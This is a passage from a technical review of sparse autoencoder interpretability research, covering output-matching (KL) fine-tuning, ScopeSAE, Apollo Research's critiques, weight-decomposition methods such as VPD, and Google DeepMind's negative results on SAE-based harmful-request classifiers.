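That removes two of the four results against end-to-end training and weakens some of the evidence for cheaper output matching. Chen and colleagues had reported that adapting the model raised its best SCR score from 0.448 to 0.526 and its best TPP score from 0.372 to 0.412. Their score for sparse probing with one feature rose by 0.028, from 0.732 to 0.760, but Chanin estimated that two single runs must differ by at least 0.035 on this test for the difference to be reliable. That estimate comes from a different SAE at the same layer of the same model, so it applies only approximately.

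RAVEL did better in the audit. Its main score varied by only 0.2% between runs, and it was one of the few measures that could distinguish similar SAEs. Chanin could not check it against known features because it requires intervening on a real language model. The audit did not cover the absorption metric, which tests for one particular failure rather than general quality.

The low RAVEL score is the strongest evidence against Karvonen's e2e SAEs. RAVEL measures what happens to the model's output when someone changes a feature, so an SAE trained on outputs would be expected to do well on it. An SAE that preserves the output when all its features are in place evidently won't always give clean effects when someone changes only a few of them.

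None of these tests directly measures whether the model depends on a given feature. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) examined features that respond to a single token, in six language models and three families of SAE. Removing such a feature lowered the model's score for that token. However, for the same token, the model could depend heavily on the feature from one SAE family and very little on the feature from another. The paper recommends adding such a test to SAE evaluations. This would come closer than SAEBench does to measuring what Braun and colleagues meant by functional importance.

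### Use in Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind used KL fine-tuning in Gemma Scope 2, an open collection of SAEs and related tools for its Gemma 3 models, released in December 2025. The SAEs cover every layer of models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, write that they first trained them on reconstruction and then fine-tuned "a select few" with this loss:

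L = (MSE + αβ · KL)/(1 + β), with α = MSE/KL

The researcher chooses β, the weight of the KL term relative to the MSE. Setting β = 1 gives Karvonen's loss. In that case, an MSE of 0.2 and a KL divergence of 0.001 give α = 200 and a loss of (0.2 + 200 × 0.001)/2 = 0.2.

The KL term affects training even though the loss always equals the MSE, because the training procedure treats α as a fixed number when it works out how to change the SAE's weights. With α fixed, reducing the KL divergence in the example by 1% lowers the loss by 0.001, as much as reducing the MSE by 1%. In an unscaled sum of the two terms, a 1% reduction in the MSE would lower the loss 200 times as much as a 1% reduction in the KL divergence.

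McDougall and colleagues evaluated how well their SAEs trade sparsity against reconstruction, how often features activate and how well a language model can explain those features. The release shows that a major laboratory considered KL fine-tuning worth using on some SAEs, but it provides no evidence of how much it helped, because they did not compare any SAE before and after.

### When the SAE improves the model's predictions

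Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) did measure the effect of KL fine-tuning, in a control experiment on an unusual kind of SAE. In *ScopeSAE*, they trained a single TopK SAE to reconstruct activations from several layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For each token, they used gradients to estimate which layer's activation contributed most to the prediction, and gave the SAE only that activation.

With 64 active features, putting the SAE's output back into the model lowered the cross-entropy loss by 0.20, so the model predicted text better with the SAE than without it. An ordinary TopK SAE raised the loss by 0.10.

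The main version of ScopeSAE uses the actual next token to choose the layer, both in training and in testing, so that choice could leak information about the token the model is supposed to predict. Zeng and colleagues repeated the experiment using the model's own most likely token instead, and the CE loss still fell, by 0.206. Access to the right answer therefore does not explain the effect.

The improvement came entirely from tokens that the model already predicted correctly. When the model's own prediction determined the layer, the loss fell by 0.469 on those tokens and rose by 0.167 on the others. The SAE seems to have made the model more confident in its top prediction, whether or not it was right.

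Zeng and colleagues then froze the encoder and fine-tuned the decoder on MSE plus KL for about 20 million tokens. The KL divergence from the original model fell from 495 to 98. These figures appear to be totals over 512-token texts, which would make them about 0.97 and 0.19 per token. The CE loss change went from −0.20 to +0.07, so the improvement disappeared once the SAE was trained to match the model's own predictions.

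Changing the decoder alone thus removed about 80% of the divergence, another sign that a short output-matching stage can correct much of the error without changing when features activate. The results also show that CE loss can be a misleading measure of faithfulness. Before fine-tuning, ScopeSAE predicted text better than the ordinary TopK SAE, with a lower CE loss, but reproduced the model's behaviour less faithfully, with a KL divergence of 495 compared with 109.

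## Apollo's wider doubts and the turn to weights, 2025 to 2026

In January 2025, researchers at Apollo Research extended the objection from reconstruction training to any method that breaks up one layer's activations in isolation, including local SAEs, single neurons and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance. They argued that such methods are likely to find features of the activations rather than the model's own features. Features of the activations give a short description of the numbers at one layer. The model's own features make the network's whole chain of computation as simple as possible.

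The researchers gave four examples but did not work out which of them an output-matching loss would fix, so readers have to infer this from the loss itself.

### Structure that the model ignores

A model might compute a function of two inputs, x and y, and treat them as independent even though every pair (x, y) in the data lies on a complicated curve. The curve still appears in the activations, which are only transformed inputs, so a local SAE can learn features for stretches of it. Real data contain far more regularities of this kind than a finite model can use.

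Output matching solves this problem only for structure that the rest of the network discards, because the loss doesn't reward an SAE for representing anything that leaves the output unchanged. In this example, x and y both affect the output, and the SAE is trained only on points on the curve. A feature that points at one short stretch of the curve preserves the output there about as well as separate features for x and y, with one active feature instead of two. The sparsity penalty would therefore still favour features that follow the curve.

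### A dictionary with the wrong resolution

Suppose the activations lie along a curve in ten dimensions. An SAE with 500 features might assign each feature a tiny segment of the curve. The model might use only 100 directions, coarse along most of the curve but very fine in a few segments that matter to later layers. Most of the SAE's features would then have no close match among the model's directions, and most of the model's directions would have none among the SAE's features. In GPT-2 small, SAEs trained on the input to the first layer learn a similar set of small-segment features for a token's position in the text.

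Output matching should help here, because errors on the crucial segments change the output most. But it would not lead the SAE to the model's 100 directions. The loss penalizes active features, not dictionary size, so 500 fine segments can achieve a loss at least as low. Pure e2e SAEs learned different features from different seeds, which shows that the output only loosely constrains which features an SAE learns.

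### Blue squares

In the third example, a model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. Let b, r, s and c be perpendicular directions of length one for blue, red, square and circle, so that the activation for a blue square is b + s. Two dictionaries of four features can both reproduce every activation exactly:

- The separate dictionary contains b, r, s and c. A blue square activates two features with strength 1, so the L1 penalty is 2φ.
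- The composed dictionary contains (b + s)/√2 and its three counterparts. A blue square activates one feature with strength √2, so the penalty is about 1.41φ.

Both dictionaries pass the same activation to the later layers, so the squared error, the KL divergence and the errors at later layers are zero for both. Only the sparsity penalty differs. The loss would be lower for the composed features under local, e2e and e2e+downstream training, although no later layer uses them. A smaller φ shrinks this difference but does not reverse it.

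Larger cases can turn out differently. Twenty colours and twenty shapes need 40 separate features but 400 composed ones, which might not fit in the dictionary. The Apollo researchers also noted that separate features can be sparser when several are active in each group. For instance, three active colours and three active shapes make six separate features but nine combinations. They argued that the model need not use the sparsest set, so sparsity can't show which set it uses.

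### By-products of a computation

The last example is a layer of ten ReLU neurons that computes x² from x. The next layer's weights read only the direction in the ten-dimensional activation space that gives x². PCA or a local SAE would probably return several directions, none of them the right one. In a large model, 40,000 neurons might compute 80,000 such functions in overlapping groups. The features found there could look interpretable without matching anything the model reads.

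Output matching helps most in this example. Only one direction affects the small network's output, so a single feature along it preserves the output at the lowest sparsity penalty. A reader pointed out that PCA finds the same direction when applied to the gradients of the output instead of the activations, and e2e training learns from those gradients. With thousands of overlapping functions, an e2e SAE could still merge functions that often occur together, just as it would merge colour and shape. The 2024 experiments do not test this example, because their SAEs worked on the residual stream, which receives a layer's results only after its output weights have removed the directions that don't affect those results.

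### Whether the model's own division matters

The Apollo researchers counted e2e SAEs among the methods that use more of the right information, but doubted that any public method, in its basic form, could handle all four examples.

One reader replied that accounting for effects on the output largely solves the first problem, and that the others matter less than they seem. People can use a feature they understand even if the model divides things up differently. For example, red squares and red circles together cover everything red, so the effects of those two features on later layers also show the effect of red.

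One author replied that this argument would defend single neurons equally well, because neurons represent the activations without error and one could also recover the model's own features from them by studying the later layers. Recovering those features is the whole purpose of a decomposition. The reader accepted part of this but held that neurons are much harder to read than concepts like "red square".

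Composed features are good enough for finding out what information a model holds. They are worse for tracing how it computes, since a circuit diagram would show four features where the model has two variables. The 2024 paper's aim of explaining the network's behaviour requires something closer to tracing the computation.

### Decomposing weights

Apollo Research was already trying another remedy, decomposing the weights. Later in January 2025, *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which splits a trained network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. The training objective favors components that are as simple as possible, with only a few needed for any one input.

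APD worked on small toy networks, but each component took as much memory as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the memory needed by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one matrices, which read one direction from the input and write to one direction in the output. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended this to a toy transformer and to part of GPT-2 small.

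In May 2026, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed a complete small language model, apart from its embeddings, with a method called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). The original weights stay fixed, and each matrix W becomes a sum of rank-one subcomponents plus a remainder Δ that training keeps small:

W = Σ u꜀v꜀ᵀ + Δ

For every token, a second network estimates how much the output depends on each subcomponent. This estimate, g꜀, runs from 0 (removable) to 1 (needed), and training pushes it down. The method then scales each subcomponent by a factor m꜀ between g꜀ and 1, scales Δ by a factor between 0 and 1, and penalises the KL divergence between the original output and the new one.

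VPD therefore shares the goal of an e2e SAE but must pass a stricter test. An e2e SAE must match the model's output only when its inactive features are at zero, while VPD must match it whether the unneeded subcomponents are removed, kept or partly kept. Training tries some combinations at random and searches for others that do the most damage. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that this prevents feature splitting, because if VPD replaced one mechanism with many specialised copies, switching on the unneeded copies would make the result too large and point it in the wrong direction.

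The model had four layers and 67 million parameters, 28 million of them outside the embeddings. VPD used about 10,000 subcomponents in total and 205 per token on average. When the researchers varied the number of subcomponents available eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (counted slightly differently from the 10,000). In transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input, the number in use grew almost in proportion to the dictionary size.

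One test shows that a matched output can mislead. After "The princess lost", the model gave "her" a probability of 0.586. Using only six subcomponents raised this to 0.895, which looks like a complete explanation. But when the researchers searched for the most damaging way to restore the supposedly unneeded parts, the probability fell below 0.0005. A version trained to withstand such changes needed 150 subcomponents, and the probability still dropped to 0.443. An e2e SAE's matched output could mislead in the same way.

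VPD itself is far from fully robust. A 20-step search for a damaging combination produced a KL divergence of 0.83, and a 320-step search produced 40. Deleting all the weight matrices produced about 67. Keeping only the subcomponents marked as needed raised the CE loss from 2.71 to 2.94.

VPD had a better trade-off between sparsity and CE loss than transcoders trained on activations, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers matched the methods' objectives. They also showed a language model texts that activated a given feature, along with one that did not belong, and asked it to pick out the odd one. VPD scored about as well as locally trained transcoders and better than transcoders trained end to end. End-to-end training thus seems to have made transcoder features less coherent, whereas the 2024 tests had found no such effect for e2e+downstream SAEs.

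By then Braun, Bushnaq and Sharkey, who had co-founded Apollo Research, were working at Goodfire, an interpretability company. In a summary of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers called the approach "more-or-less ready" for models people care about. That is optimistic for a method demonstrated on a model with 67 million parameters. A reader also questioned the method's reliance on parts that matter for only a few tokens, since the most important circuits, such as any involved in deception, might be active on many tokens.

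### Negative results at Google DeepMind

Doubts about SAEs were also growing elsewhere. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that SAEs had failed to help with the practical task of detecting harmful requests to a chat model. They trained classifiers on requests disguised with some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and tested them on requests disguised with different ones. They expected a classifier based on a few SAE features to work better on unfamiliar jailbreaks because it would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

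The opposite happened. An ordinary linear probe on the activations was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. A single SAE feature could not fit even the training set, while about 20 features fitted it but did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse than probes on the original activations, so the SAEs had lost relevant information. The team decided to give fundamental SAE research lower priority, although Google DeepMind still released Gemma Scope 2 that December.

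Marks, whose circuit experiments had helped to motivate e2e training, objected that even a perfect SAE might not make such classifiers generalise better. The team replied that it had based its decision on several failed applications and known faults in SAEs, not on this experiment alone. SAEs had been useful in one respect, because a feature for question marks showed that only the harmless examples contained questions. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by other researchers, likewise reported that SAE-based classifiers did not consistently beat simpler ones, and suggested that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to usefulness.

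Smith and colleagues reported no tests of output-trained SAEs. Such an SAE might keep more of the lost information if that information affects the model's response, but it would still be compared with a probe that was already almost perfect.

### Nearly random SAEs

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether the usual tests distinguish a trained SAE from a largely random one. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with some parts held at or near random values. One version had fixed random feature directions, and another had fixed random encoder weights. In a "soft-frozen" version, the feature directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The table gives results at layer 12 with 160 active features.

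| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen directions | Random directions | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| RAVEL | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues overstated their result when they concluded that their baselines "match" trained SAEs. Across three layers in two models, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. The soft-frozen version, which did best on RAVEL, is also less random than its name suggests. Its encoder was free to learn, and a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned part 0.6 times its total length. Still, the gaps are small for tests meant to show whether an SAE has found the model's own features.

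All of these SAEs were trained on reconstruction, so the study did not test e2e training either, but two of its results are still relevant to output matching. Soft-frozen SAEs preserved the model's output about as well as fully trained ReLU SAEs, measured by KL divergence and CE loss, so a low KL divergence does not show that an SAE has learned the right directions. At layer 19 of the same model, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on RAVEL, so at some layers the test can hardly distinguish learned features from random ones. The low RAVEL scores of Karvonen's end-to-end SAEs are therefore weaker evidence against their features.
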